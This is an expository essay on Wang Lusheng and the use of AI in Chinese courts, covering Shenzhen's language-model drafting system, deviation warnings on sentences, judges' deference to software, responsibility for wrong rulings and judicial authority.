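# Wang Lusheng on algorithms in Chinese courts and the role of the human judge

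## Wang Lusheng and the use of AI in Chinese courts

Wang Lusheng (王禄生) is a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing. Wang studies how Chinese courts use artificial intelligence and judicial big data, the judgments and case files that courts collect in bulk and analyse by computer. (Lusheng Wang, the computer scientist at City University of Hong Kong, is a different person.) Many Chinese judges already use software that finds earlier cases, drafts parts of judgments and, in some courts, alerts them when a ruling looks unusual. The field's main questions are how much of a decision can be left to software and who is responsible for the result.

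### Posts and projects

Wang's career ties the university closely to the courts. By 2019 Wang directed a research base for judicial big data that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, had set up in the law school, according to China Justice Observer's *Big Data, AI and China's Justice* (2019). In November 2024 Wang was director of the university's Social Science Department and president of the Digital Law Research Society of the Jiangsu Law Society, a provincial association whose meetings bring together academics, judges and prosecutors, according to Southeast University School of Law's *The 2024 Annual Conference of the Digital Law Research Association of Jiangsu* (2025). At the conference that month, Wang and others, including the president of a district court in the city of Nantong, unveiled the plaque of a joint digital law workstation.

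University notices of this kind record talks, visits and software, but do not list Wang's law-review articles or summarise their arguments. In May 2019 Wang spoke at Tsinghua University about question-answering robots, programs that answer legal questions in conversation. Wang discussed their weaknesses and proposed work on their store of legal knowledge, conversation over several turns, and dialogue that responds to emotion. The source is Southeast University School of Law's *Researcher Wang Lusheng from Law School of Southeast University was Invited* (2019).

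At a seminar in Nanjing that September, Wang presented Xiaofa (小法), a robot developed by Wang's team to answer legal enquiries. It had by then handled 15.4 million consultations and had 500,000 entries in its legal database. Wang sorted robots of this type into four generations. In the first, people write the knowledge base by hand and the program matches keywords. The second uses a partly automated knowledge base to answer single questions in particular fields of law. The third covers more fields and can follow a conversation. The fourth would add to its own knowledge and talk with some show of feeling. Wang placed Xiaofa between the second and the third. Xiaofa does not judge cases, but China Justice Observer also credited Wang's research base with products for the Supreme People's Court and local courts.

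The team's later work moved to large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read case files and draft documents. The team released the first version of its legal model, Faheng (法衡, roughly "the scales of law"), at the November 2024 meeting. The developers had built a collection of cases, statutes and scholarship, trained the model with feedback from legal experts, and connected it to a search function for looking up material before answering. A second version, Faheng-R1, followed in March 2025. China Daily's *Southeast University launches China's first deep reasoning legal AI model 'Faheng-R1'* (2025) described it as the first model from a Chinese university to apply deep reasoning, or working through a problem in steps before answering, to law. It gives legal advice, drafts text and analyses cases for lawyers, companies and the public. Testing began inside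 the law school, and the team offered its training data for reuse.

Wang's own contribution to Faheng is less clear. Southeast University School of Law's *The School of Law, Southeast University Held a Thematic Salon* (2025) names a colleague, Bi Sheng, as the main developer. Wang appears as the team's spokesperson. Southeast University School of Law's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Legislation Seminar Successfully Held* (2025) reports that Wang presented two further versions in May 2025, when a delegation from Nanjing University came to discuss AI in law-making. These were Faheng-R1E, which the team had adapted for use in judicial settings, and a planned Faheng-M1 with 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. So Wang does build legal AI, at least as the head of projects, and judges court technology as a member of a group that has supplied it. That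 position gives Wang technical knowledge that few law professors have, but also an interest in the technology's success.

The provincial society also co-hosted a forum in Nanjing on November 28, 2026, on law in the age of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps. Chen Bin (陈彬, 2026) reported in *专家学者共商智能体时代的数字法治与知识产权* that Southeast University released another model at the forum, this one for the bodies that investigate official misconduct.

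### What a smart court is and why China built it

A smart court (智慧法院) is a court whose filing, trials, enforcement and management run on shared digital systems, including AI. Wang noted at the Nanjing seminar that the State Council, China's cabinet, had included the term in its national informatisation plan for 2016 to 2020. China Justice Observer reported that the science ministry planned to spend 900 million yuan (about 126 million US dollars) on the field.

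Li Jianli, a judge at the Supreme People's Court's information centre, described the programme at the same seminar. Parties can bring and follow a case online, partly through the messaging app WeChat. Judges have software that supports them at trial, and there are separate platforms for matters such as parole and road accidents. A management system underlies all of this, connecting courts across the country and collecting data on every court, judge and case in real time. Court leaders can use it to assess individual judges' performance.

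Heavy caseloads gave courts a reason to build AI systems. A personnel reform in the 2010s had left fewer people to decide cases, because it admitted only some of the existing judges to a fixed quota of posts. The law professor Zheng Xi (郑曦, 2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, attributes technology companies' part in court AI to the courts' caseload and the companies' pursuit of profit. Zheng Xi argues that the companies have become more than suppliers, because they process the courts' data, control parts of the procedure and in substance take part in adjudication.

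Courts also wanted more consistent rulings, since two judges can decide much the same facts differently. A 2024 article on the ethics of smart justice, *智慧司法的伦理风险及其应对*, lists similar judgments in similar cases and greater public trust among the programme's main aims. It also warns that the technology may remove ethical considerations from individual cases and so lose the trust it was meant to build. Official hopes were high from early on. In 2017 Cui Yadong, then president of Shanghai's high court, published a paper titled *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*.

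Caseloads may not fully explain this enthusiasm, since courts in many countries are overloaded. In *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on the Chinese reforms from 2013 to 2022, Papagianneas (2024) adds an ideological explanation. Papagianneas argues that Marxist-Leninist ideas about the role of law and courts in government made automation easy to embrace, and that the main conviction behind the reform was that technology would make the administration of justice a real science, fairer and more efficient. The two explanations are compatible, since backlogs explain the demand for automation and the belief in a science of judging helps explain why it met so little resistance.

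The terminology has since changed, and Jia Yu (贾宇, 2024), in *论数字法院*, distinguishes the newer "digital court" from the earlier smart court. Developers of a digital court break down case data, build a model for one specific situation and embed it in daily work, where it continuously checks the quality of cases and warns of risks. The first of Jia's conditions is that the judge must remain central.

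### The tools, from the hearing to the judgment

Speech recognition, which transcribes hearings as people speak, is the best-known and least controversial tool. At the 2019 seminar, Gao Guibin, a vice-president of iFLYTEK, the company behind much of this software, said he expected AI to take over the routine matters that make up 80% of a court's workload and leave the other 20% to people. Gao was describing a goal, and his company had a commercial interest in courts adopting AI.

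Next, software reads the electronic case file, picks out the parties, dates, sums of money and evidence, and arranges them in an index. Similar-case retrieval then uses such features to search for earlier judgments that resemble the case before the judge, and can show the relevant statutes beside them. For criminal cases, some courts have added sentence suggestions, which propose a penalty based on the case's features and past practice. The idea dates back to at least December 2017. Wang Wenyu (2022), in *The Possible Space, Inherent Limit and Prospect of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, cites a press report from that month on a review meeting for a sentencing assistant at the high court of Hainan province.

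A deviation warning comes later, once the judge has a result in mind, and alerts the judge that a draft judgment or sentence differs from what the system predicts from similar cases. Finally, drafting tools write passages of the judgment. A tool's errors matter more the closer it comes to the outcome. A judge who was in the room can correct a slip in the transcript, but may find it much harder to notice that a set of "similar" cases is misleading.

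At first, provinces and cities built their own versions. Zheng Xi lists Shanghai's "206 System", Beijing's "Rui Faguan" (睿法官, "wise judge") and Jiangsu's "legal affairs cloud", among others. In September 2024, a district court in Zhuhai, in the southern province of Guangdong, began using a platform with a large language model that the court itself had trained.

Stephen Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, relayed a statement from the Supreme People's Court that AI had a role in every verdict, and a report that it had cut judges' workload by more than a third. Such sweeping claims call for some care. The same programme covers transcription and filing as well as advice on the ruling, so "a role" can mean very little.

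All these tools depend on past judgments, and public access to those judgments has varied. Courts put about 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Since January 2024, court staff have had a separate national database on their internal network. An outside scholar who wants to check what a system has learned from past cases therefore has less material than the courts do.

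### The Shenzhen system

Courts in Shenzhen, the technology centre beside Hong Kong, have gone furthest in using language models. The city's intermediate court began developing its system with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned eleven judges to the project full time. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the system from the start, compared these judges to product managers in a technology firm. The developers further trained an existing Chinese language model on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments and legal scholarship. At launch, the model was about as large as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the courts have since upgraded it several times.

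A module that checks new filings went into trial use in January 2024. On June 28, the city's courts opened the full system for civil and commercial cases, and they later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. The system now covers 85 procedures. Before a hearing, it summarises the facts, identifies the points in dispute and proposes questions for the judge to ask, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges.

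The system's main function is to draft the reasoning of a judgment. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge then revises those reasons. This order follows the official position, set out in rules by the Supreme People's Court, that AI may assist a judge but may not decide cases.

Liu, who visited about twenty judges and developers in the second half of 2024, told Yicai that many judges resisted the system at first but changed their minds after trying it. Judges who handle small-loan disputes mostly stayed uninterested because such cases need little reasoning. Some judges also thought it was weak on very complex cases, though several company-law judges disagreed and used it for those cases. One senior judge valued its memory because a person will overlook something in a case with a great many facts, however careful their notes.

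In *从辅助办案到数智原生*, Wu Lingshan (吴灵珊, 2026) reported the main figures from a white paper that the courts published in September 2026. By August 31, 2026, judges had used the system in more than 700,000 cases, up from the 600,000 that the courts had announced earlier in the year. The system had helped to draft 678,000 documents and to read the files of 609,000 cases. File work that once took a whole day could in some situations take well under an hour.

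Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, a rise of about half. William Zheng (2026) noted in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that this was 261 cases above the average for Guangdong, Shenzhen's province. The courts also reported a 48% fall in the rate of appeals and a 65% fall in the rate at which higher courts changed a ruling or sent it back.

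These are the courts' own figures, and they do not isolate the effect of AI. The white paper also credits other changes made alongside the software, including new case management, more specialised trial work and efforts to motivate staff. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is blurred because the system was already running for half of 2024. A better test would compare similar judges with and without the software over the same months. The fall in appeals could be due to better judgments or to a change in the mix of cases. The figures do establish that judges with very full dockets used the system on a very large scale.

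According to Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), the Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into its national case-handling platform, 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces are testing them, and wider adoption will follow. Liu expects this expansion to be expensive and doubts that the computing costs would be worth it for some courts in central and western China, which have lighter caseloads and still do much of their work on paper.

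## How far algorithms can do a judge's work

Whether other courts should copy Shenzhen depends on how much of a judge's work software can do, as well as on cost. People who argue about this often mix up three claims. The first is that an algorithm can inform a ruling, for instance by finding an earlier judgment that the judge had missed. The second is that it can predict the likely ruling from the features of a case. The third and boldest is that it can replace the judge, with its output standing as the decision. Proving one claim does not prove the next. For example, a program could predict 90% of sentences correctly and still give no reason why a defendant should go to prison.

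### Informing, predicting and replacing

Chinese courts have long acted on the view that software can inform a ruling. The English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a 2017 report on the computerisation of the courts, prefaced its passage on deviation warnings by noting that a judge can know only a limited number of cases. According to a 2023 edition cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, more than 97% of courts had systems that automatically suggested similar cases, and 91% used sentencing tools. These figures don't show how often judges consult the tools or follow them, because they are percentages of courts rather than cases.

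Some Chinese systems also predict sentences. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes a prosecutor in Shanghai whose system finds similar theft cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the likely sentence. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, an overview of AI tools in criminal justice, lists Xiao Baogong, a sentencing prediction system named after a Song-dynasty official remembered in Chinese tradition as an incorruptible judge.

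A forecast of the court's decision helps a defence lawyer advise a client on a plea, because the lawyer mostly needs to know what the court will probably do. It is less useful to the judge, who needs to know what the court should do and cannot find that out by forecasting their own decision. Zuo (2020), in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, recalls a related distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between the participant who reasons within the law and the observer who studies it from outside, as someone predicting decisions does.

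Official policy in China does not propose replacing judges with AI. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI set a goal of high-level "assistive support" at every stage of a case by 2030, and Sprick notes that they rule out AI decisions however far the technology advances. The court's president, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Industry took a similar position early on. Gao Guibin of iFLYTEK said at the 2019 seminar that AI should assist judges and not replace them in deciding cases, as China Justice Observer reported.

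Reports of Wang's talks and projects do not show which of the three claims Wang accepts, or on what grounds. The projects do imply that software can inform a ruling, since the team adapted a version of Faheng for judicial settings. It is less clear from them whether software can predict rulings or replace judges. Wang's classification of legal robots into four generations does not answer these questions, because it covers programs that answer enquiries.

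### Inside a deviation warning

Deviation warnings are the hardest case for the claims, because they use a prediction to check the judge. The Diplomat (2019) described an early form, an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying to develop to supervise judges as well as assist them. The reports of Wang's talks do not cover the warning mechanism, but other researchers have published enough to show how one can work and where it can fail.

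In a hypothetical case, an employee secretly uses company money to start a business, repays it before trial and confesses. The judge drafts a sentence of 20 months.

The system starts from a collection of past judgments. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of how AI might spot unusual sentences, used 460,486 records from the public judgments website. Such a collection contains only what judges chose to write down and courts chose to publish. If a judge was lenient because of something that came out at the hearing but did not mention it in the judgment, the data will contain a light sentence with no explanation.

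Next, software extracts the facts that matter for sentencing, here the sum, the repayment and the confession. Ordinary cases with standard wording cause the least trouble. Shuai Yinan (帅奕男, 2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, argues that assistance systems have trouble with recognition and reasoning in complex cases, cases that attract wide public attention, and new kinds of dispute. A judge would also most value a second opinion in these cases.

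The system then looks for similar cases, but someone has to decide which features count and how heavily. Two employees may have taken the same sum, one to start a business and the other to pay a hospital bill, and a program that gives most weight to the sum will rate their cases as nearly identical. Whether the cases are legally alike depends on why the law punishes the conduct, which word counts do not show.

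The system computes an expected result from the matched cases, in this example 12 months. It could take an average, or it could skip explicit matching and use a trained model to predict the sentence. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* used the second method, with a long short-term memory network, a type of model that processes text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. The researchers then used a coefficient to flag outlying sentences and found the most deviation in cases of dealing in obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds.

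For misappropriation, the researchers also used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each factor. As expected, confession reduced the sentence and larger sums increased it. But the estimated effect of using the money for business was anomalous, and the researchers suggested that this might be a source of deviant sentences. A system that learned from those judgments could reproduce the anomaly in its expected sentence for the invented employee.

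Last comes the comparison with the draft. The gap is the difference between the draft and the expected sentence, divided by the expected sentence:

(20 − 12) ÷ 12 = 67%

With an alert threshold of 30%, the system warns the judge. Any draft between 8.4 and 15.6 months would have passed.

The result depends on the accuracy of the earlier steps. Suppose the employee had also forged invoices to hide the withdrawals and the software missed this. If counting the forgery would have raised the expected sentence to 16 months, the gap would have been 25% and no alert would have appeared. The judge's draft is the same either way, so the software's mistake alone causes the warning.

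A fixed percentage also ignores how much sentences normally vary. Suppose sentences for similar cases follow a bell curve around 12 months, so that a 20-month draft is 67% above the average. If the standard deviation is 6 months, about one sentence in eleven will be at least that long, and the draft is severe but not very unusual. If the standard deviation is 2 months, only about one in 30,000 will be. Percentages also treat short and long sentences oddly. One extra month on an expected three months sets off the alert, while an extra two and a half years on an expected ten years does not.

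A more basic limit is that an alert shows only that a draft sentence is unusual, and an unusual sentence may be right. The absence of an alert shows even less. If the employee were innocent and the judge drafted a sentence of exactly 12 months, the gap would be zero and there would be no alert. Legal experts reviewed only two of the flagged cases in *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, far too few to show how often a flag marks a real error.

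There is still a serious case for checking sentences, since a defendant's punishment should not depend on which judge is on duty. Wu Yuhao (吴雨豪, 2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, measured how much sentences varied by judge in nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, a small number departed from it markedly, and fewer still did so across several offences. Wu recommends respecting the discretion of judges near the norm, concentrating on the outliers, and placing procedural controls on the algorithm.

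Wu's evidence supports a narrower tool than an alert on every draft. A judge who is much harsher than colleagues over hundreds of comparable cases probably has a habit that needs explaining, but one harsh sentence may reflect unusually serious facts. Alerts on single drafts can also distort the data they rely on. If the judge in the example cuts the sentence to 15 months to clear the warning, the database gains another sentence near the average, and the next judge who wants to depart from the average looks more unusual. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that alerts already discourage nuanced reasoning.

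### What language models changed

Several of these weaknesses are specific to older software. Programs that relied on fixed lists of features could miss the forged invoices because forgery wasn't on the list. A large language model can read the whole file, connect facts that witnesses describe in different words, and find a relevant precedent that shares no keywords with the case. It can also write out reasons, as the Shenzhen system does. Objections about missed facts, clumsy matching and narrow coverage therefore weaken as models improve, though a court would still need to measure the remaining errors.

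The reports on Faheng do not record whether Wang sees language models as improving legal AI or overturning it. Faheng's design fits the first view better, since its developers evidently did not expect fluency alone to supply legal knowledge, though that design choice does not amount to a theory of what language models can do.

The Supreme People's Court introduced its own model, Faxin (法信), in November 2024 and had far more material to train it on. According to Sprick, the training data come from four collections: the public judgments website, with almost 160 million decisions; a database of selected and edited cases; a library of laws, cases and scholarship; and an internal service that answers court staff's questions about applying the law. The court's publishing house managed the project, and a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company Modelbest developed the model.

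These sources deal with part of the data problem because edited cases and internal answers contain guidance that raw judgments lack. An outside developer could not easily obtain all of this material. But the court has published no score for Faxin on LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal AI, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well Faxin handles legal tasks.

Sprick reports that other models tested on LawBench did remarkably well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, and fairly well at picking out legally relevant events. They did substantially worse when they had to cite the applicable articles of law or apply them accurately. So a model can predict the right sentence without being able to identify the law that justifies it, which is good evidence for distinguishing prediction from judging.

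The evidence is weaker on what models can do now, because Sprick does not name the models tested, and a newer one connected to a database of statutes should make far fewer citation errors. Engineers know how to reduce such errors, which makes them a weak basis for a court's argument for human judges.

Faxin also raises a political objection that a more capable model would not resolve. Faxin is marketed as a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation", and Sprick reads the project as a way to extend political control over the courts. LawBench draws on questions from the state judicial examination. In one that Sprick cites, candidates must pick the item that does not belong to the "socialist rule of law", and the correct answer is "openness and fairness". A correct answer to such a question shows that a model has learned the official formula. If the builders want a certain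 orientation, a more capable model may apply it more consistently.

### Calculation and reasons

Lei Lei, a legal theorist at China University of Political Science and Law, argues more fully against replacing judges with algorithms. In *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, Lei (2025) writes that these systems predict or generate new data from statistical regularities in past judgments. Lei argues that processing information about judgments is not the same as judging, and that calculation is not reasoning or argument. The methods that lawyers use to interpret and apply law therefore still have a role as long as judging means giving reasons.

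Lei also claims that algorithms cannot properly construct the facts of a case from the evidence, because they have limited knowledge of the real world and handle questions of evaluation badly. In Lei's view, they also cannot replace creative interpretation, fill a real gap in the law or correct a rule that produces the wrong result.

These claims about ability are easier to challenge than the rest of the argument. Language models already propose readings of a statute and arguments for extending it to new situations, and they are improving so fast that it is risky to claim they cannot do something. A court could test this by asking experienced judges to rate arguments for cases where the law has a gap, without telling them which arguments came from models and which from colleagues. If the judges rated them equally, Lei's claim about creative interpretation would be hard to defend.

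The claim about reasons is stronger, but it needs an account of why reasons matter. A defender of automation can reply that a model does give reasons, often fluent ones, and that human judges also sometimes reach a result by instinct and justify it afterwards. A model's text might be enough if reasons matter only as something the losing party can challenge on appeal, but not if they matter because someone has weighed the arguments and decided on the strength of them. Lei's view of judging depends on the second account, and no benchmark score can settle which account is right.

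In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (2025), Wang Yijue (王熠珏) of Beijing Jiaotong University, who has no connection to Wang Lusheng's projects, argues that an accurately predicted sentence need not be a just one. If courts have punished an offence too harshly for years, even a perfectly accurate model will predict sentences that are too harsh. Wang Yijue proposes starting from the criminal law itself and separating the part of a sentence that reflects the offender's guilt from the part meant to prevent further crime. An average of past sentences combines the two, so a judge cannot use it to work out which part to change when a defendant is just as guilty as others but much less likely to offend again.

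Lei still sees uses for the technology, such as corpus linguistics, the study of word use in large collections of text. It can show a judge how people ordinarily use a disputed term in a statute, but the judge must still decide whether ordinary usage should govern the case. In a later article, *数字司法的方法论立场* (2026), Lei contrasts seeing courts as instruments of social governance, to be judged by results, with seeing them as bodies that apply law and protect rights. Lei wants the legal view to be the foundation and the concern with results to be a tool. Under this approach, a court could use a forecast of 12 months as a prompt to review a draft sentence of 20 months, but not as the reason for changing it.

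## Judges' deference, responsibility for rulings and the authority of courts

Under Lei's approach, judges should treat a forecast only as a prompt. Whether they can depends partly on what happens to them when they ignore it.

Wang has written about the risks of court AI, but the works that cite Wang report only brief conclusions. Zheng Xi credits Wang with finding, in a 2018 article, that technical and judicial discourse conflict when courts use AI, which means roughly that engineers and lawyers describe the same work in different terms. For example, an engineer might call a sentence 67% above the forecast an anomaly, while a judge might call it a fair response to unusual facts. *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the judge's changing role, cites Wang's 2019 article on the risks and ethics of judicial big data for the point that even systems that learn from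 data depend on a program their designers wrote in advance. Neither work attributes to Wang an argument about deference, responsibility or authority. Other scholars make the fuller arguments on those subjects, and Wang may not agree with them.

### Why judges follow the system

A judge may follow a wrong suggestion out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. A judge may also defer under pressure, checking the suggestion and disagreeing with it but following it anyway because superiors will record or question a departure. Suppose the judge in the misappropriation example cuts the sentence from 20 months to 15 after the alert. A judge with automation bias assumes that the software detected something and doesn't reread the file. A judge under pressure rereads it and still thinks 20 months is right, but cuts the sentence to avoid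 a conversation with the head of the division.

Zheng Xi partly blames anchoring, the tendency of a number seen early to pull later estimates towards it. If that is right, it matters when the judge sees the number. A judge who sees "12 months" before opening the file starts from that figure, whereas a deviation warning arrives after the judge has settled on 20 months. The Shenzhen system waits for the judge's preliminary decision before it drafts reasons, which gives some protection, though by then the judge may have relied on its summary of the facts. Zheng Xi recommends training judges to recognise anchoring, but training won't help a judge who already sees the problem and fears the consequences of departing from the system's figure.

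*Human Judges* argues for software suggestions because judges often form an intuition first and look for arguments afterwards, and a conflicting suggestion forces them to argue before they decide. That could improve a ruling, provided that rejecting the suggestion leaves the judge no worse off than accepting it. Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar who studied conformity in the courts for the European Chinese Law Research Hub, describes a less encouraging pattern. Judges still reason backwards, but they start from the system's recommended outcome instead of their own intuition and then search for precedents to justify it.

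Many judges have also been unimpressed by the software. Zheng Xi reports that lower-court judges complain that it is unintelligent and sometimes refuse to use it. In Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, Benjamin Chen of the University of Hong Kong recalls judges saying that the "similar" cases a program found were not close enough to help. Automation bias is unlikely where judges think so little of the tool. Better software could increase it, since a judge who has seen many good suggestions has less reason to check the next one.

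Even judges who distrust the software face pressure to follow it. Ma Changshan (马长山, 2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, describes how Shanghai's 206 System compares a draft with rulings in similar cases from the same court and the courts above it. If the draft deviates from those rulings and the judge insists on it, the system sends it to the division head for discussion. Zheng Xi describes an alert in Suzhou that brings a case to court leaders' attention. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, the warning in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, goes to a higher court, where a person decides whether to step in and guide the lower court.

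Luo goes further, reporting that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed. One provincial high court described moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", and judges in Jiangsu, Wang's province, called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice". Neither Ma nor Luo reports a national rule that every judge must explain each deviation in writing, a stronger claim that has circulated since 2022.

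Papagianneas (2023) argues in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that smart courts are meant to reform how judges are supervised and held accountable, as well as to improve public service. Fan Chuanming (樊传明, 2025) compares the judge's position in *被敞视的法官* to that of an inmate in a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Supervisors used to step in before or after a trial, but they can now follow each stage as it happens, and everything the judge does leaves a record. Fan argues that this makes judges more careful about rules but pushes them towards a merely formal uniformity.

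Defenders can answer that some pressure is useful. Ma notes that data analysis makes it easier to find cases that a judge decided for friends or for money, and a judge who took a bribe ought to face questions. But a corrupt judge can learn the threshold and give a sentence just inside it, which is 8.5 months in the example. *Human Judges* gives the 206 System's threshold as 85%, and under the same formula that would allow both a two-month sentence and the honest judge's 20 months. A loose threshold therefore catches little corruption, but tightening it puts pressure on many honest judges.

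This evidence shows that some courts have systems that can put pressure on judges, but not how often judges give in. Ma and Zheng Xi rely on accounts from 2017 for the alerts in Shanghai and Suzhou, and Luo's article does not say how many judges or courts the fieldwork covered. Courts could use their own records to measure the effect of the alerts. In the example, a draft sentence of 15 months passes and one of 16 months sets off the alert, although the two cases are probably much alike. If judges changed the 16-month drafts far more often, the alert would be the likely cause. An unusually large number of drafts at exactly 15 months would suggest that judges were choosing sentences to avoid the alert. To separate automation bias from pressure, a court could show some alerts only to the judge and send others to the division head as well.

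### Who answers for a wrong ruling

Suppose again that the employee forged invoices, the software missed them, and the judge cut the sentence to 15 months after the warning. An appeal court then finds the sentence too light. The judge signed the judgment and should have relied on the file. The company's software missed an important fact. The court bought the software and chose a warning that made it harder for the judge to keep the better sentence.

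Under China's official rule, judicial responsibility stays with those who decide the case. Zheng Xi supports that rule but thinks it depends on the judge's independence. The law gives judicial power to the courts alone, but a company whose tool sways the judge becomes a hidden participant in the ruling, alongside the prosecution and the defence. A defendant cannot cross-examine the company, because it keeps its algorithm and data secret. Supervisors struggle to check it, because they lack the expertise and have no clear technical standards to apply. When a ruling turns out to be wrong, each party can blame another, and holding the judge liable is harder to justify.

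Zheng Xi's argument applies with most force to secret tools that judges cannot ignore without consequences, and much less to a search engine that finds a precedent anyone can read. Textbooks and expert witnesses also influence judges, but nobody thinks that textbook writers or expert witnesses share in the judgment. They differ from the secret tools because a lawyer can read the textbook and question the expert, and a judge can disregard either without a message going to the division head.

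Zheng Xi also worries that a company could build its own interests into a tool, or that a technician could build in a prejudice. A Chinese law professor quoted by Stephen Chen warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". Zheng Xi reports that iFLYTEK earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from its business with courts and other legal and political bodies. Zheng Xi shows that companies have the opportunity and motive to steer rulings, but does not identify a Chinese case in which one did.

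Sole responsibility might seem to give judges every reason to check the software. It can do the opposite if they suffer more for one kind of mistake than for another. *Human Judges* warns that judges may hand over decisions to avoid risk, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that either the judge or the system is right, and that the judge is 80% confident in 20 months. If the judge departs from the system and turns out to be wrong, the damage to the judge's career is 10 units, because the alert left a record. If the judge follows the system and it turns out to be wrong, the damage is 1 unit, because nobody is likely to notice. The expected costs are:

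Departing: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Following: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

A judge who cares only about these consequences follows the system despite thinking it is probably wrong. Departing becomes the better choice only when the judge is more than 91% confident that the system is wrong, and any effort spent on explaining the departure raises that figure. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a mistaken departure has worse consequences for the judge than a mistaken agreement. A court would have to treat unexamined agreement as seriously as an unjustified departure to remove the problem.

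*Human Judges* proposes to give judges the main responsibility for a wrong ruling and the software provider or the court a secondary share. This would give the people who can repair the software a reason to do so. But "provider or court" leaves open which of them is responsible, and the two control different things. The purchasing specification for supervision software in Shanghai's digital court calls for warning points inside the case-handling system, so that supervisors can act before a ruling instead of afterwards. The Jamestown Foundation reports that each court in Yibin's system can decide in advance which kinds of case it flags. Luo found that authorities inside the courts often define what counts as a similar case.

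So a court that buys such software also makes decisions about how judges work. It would be reasonable to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The judge would answer for reading the file and giving honest reasons, the company for software that doesn't do what the company promised, and court leaders for the threshold and for what happens after an alert. In the example, the judge would still answer for the 15 months, but the company would also answer for the missed forgery and the court for the pressure.

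Companies would still have a defence if technical standards allowed a certain rate of error and excused companies that stayed within it, as Zheng Xi suggests they could. Some allowance is unavoidable because no software is perfect, but *Human Judges* points out that even a 1% error rate could mean tens of thousands of wrongful convictions if a system handled millions of criminal cases. A standard that excused the company for those errors would need to specify who compensates the people convicted.

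If, as Wang argues, a learning system depends on a program that people wrote in advance, "the machine decided" is a poor excuse, because somebody chose the data, the goal and the tests. The link between developers and output is looser in a large language model, since the developers did not write a rule for each answer, but they still decided when the model was good enough for a court to use. This is an inference from Wang's point, and Wang may not draw it. A rule that made providers liable could also apply to Wang's own team, which developed Faheng.

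### Consistency, secrecy and public acceptance

Judicial authority is the standing that leads parties and the public to accept a court's rulings as binding and legitimate. AI could strengthen it by making rulings in similar cases more consistent, or weaken it by hiding the reasons for a ruling.

Ma gives several arguments for the first effect. A model can draw on the work of thousands of judges, while a single judge's experience is limited. The 206 System's sentencing model for theft, for example, learned from 300,000 cases across the country. Ma compares this to the way a large group's errors can cancel out in a vote, and argues that professional judges deciding separate cases are less prone to a common prejudice than voters are. The software also has no moods or favourites and gives the same output for the same input. Because it records each step, people can trace its decisions more easily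 than they can trace a judge's thoughts.

The claim about pooled experience depends on judges' errors being independent. Suppose each judge's sentences miss the right figure by about 6 months, some too high and some too low. The average of 100 independent sentences will typically be off by 0.6 months (6 ÷ √100). But if every judge is also 3 months too harsh because all follow the same policy, the average stays 3 months too harsh, whether the model has 100 cases or 300,000. Chinese judges share training, guidance and often superiors, so they are likely to make the same errors.

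Ma accepts much of this, and the same article gives one of the better accounts of the danger. A human judge's mistakes stay in that judge's cases, where others can notice and correct them, whereas an algorithm repeats its mistakes everywhere. Because the algorithm looks scientific, the people affected may not know about a mistake or be able to challenge it. Ma also sees a problem for appeals. If courts at all four levels use one algorithm, a higher court will tend to confirm what the lower court did. If each level has its own, someone has to ensure that the algorithms are equally good. In the running example, an appeal court using the same software would also expect 12 months. Another possible reason for the fall in appeals in Shenzhen, then, is that parties expect the same answer again.

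Ma argues that technology makes justice visible because online hearings and shared files let everyone in a case see more of each other. Fan disagrees, and sees the judge exposed in one direction only, to supervisors. Both may be right, but about different tools. The public can watch the judge in a livestreamed hearing, while an internal alert is visible only inside the court. Even a perfect record of the software's steps would not reveal some influences on a ruling, such as instructions from officials, which Ma concedes may never enter the file.

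Together with Ma's case, the conflict of discourses that Wang identified helps explain why consistency isn't enough. An engineer can count it a success when identical inputs produce identical outputs, but the losing party wants to know why the court treated those inputs as the ones that mattered. The party can't learn that from a secret algorithm, although secrecy doesn't necessarily make a ruling invalid. *Human Judges* cites the American case of Loomis, a defendant who challenged the use in his sentencing of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, so the sentence remained binding, but people could still reasonably doubt that it was fair.

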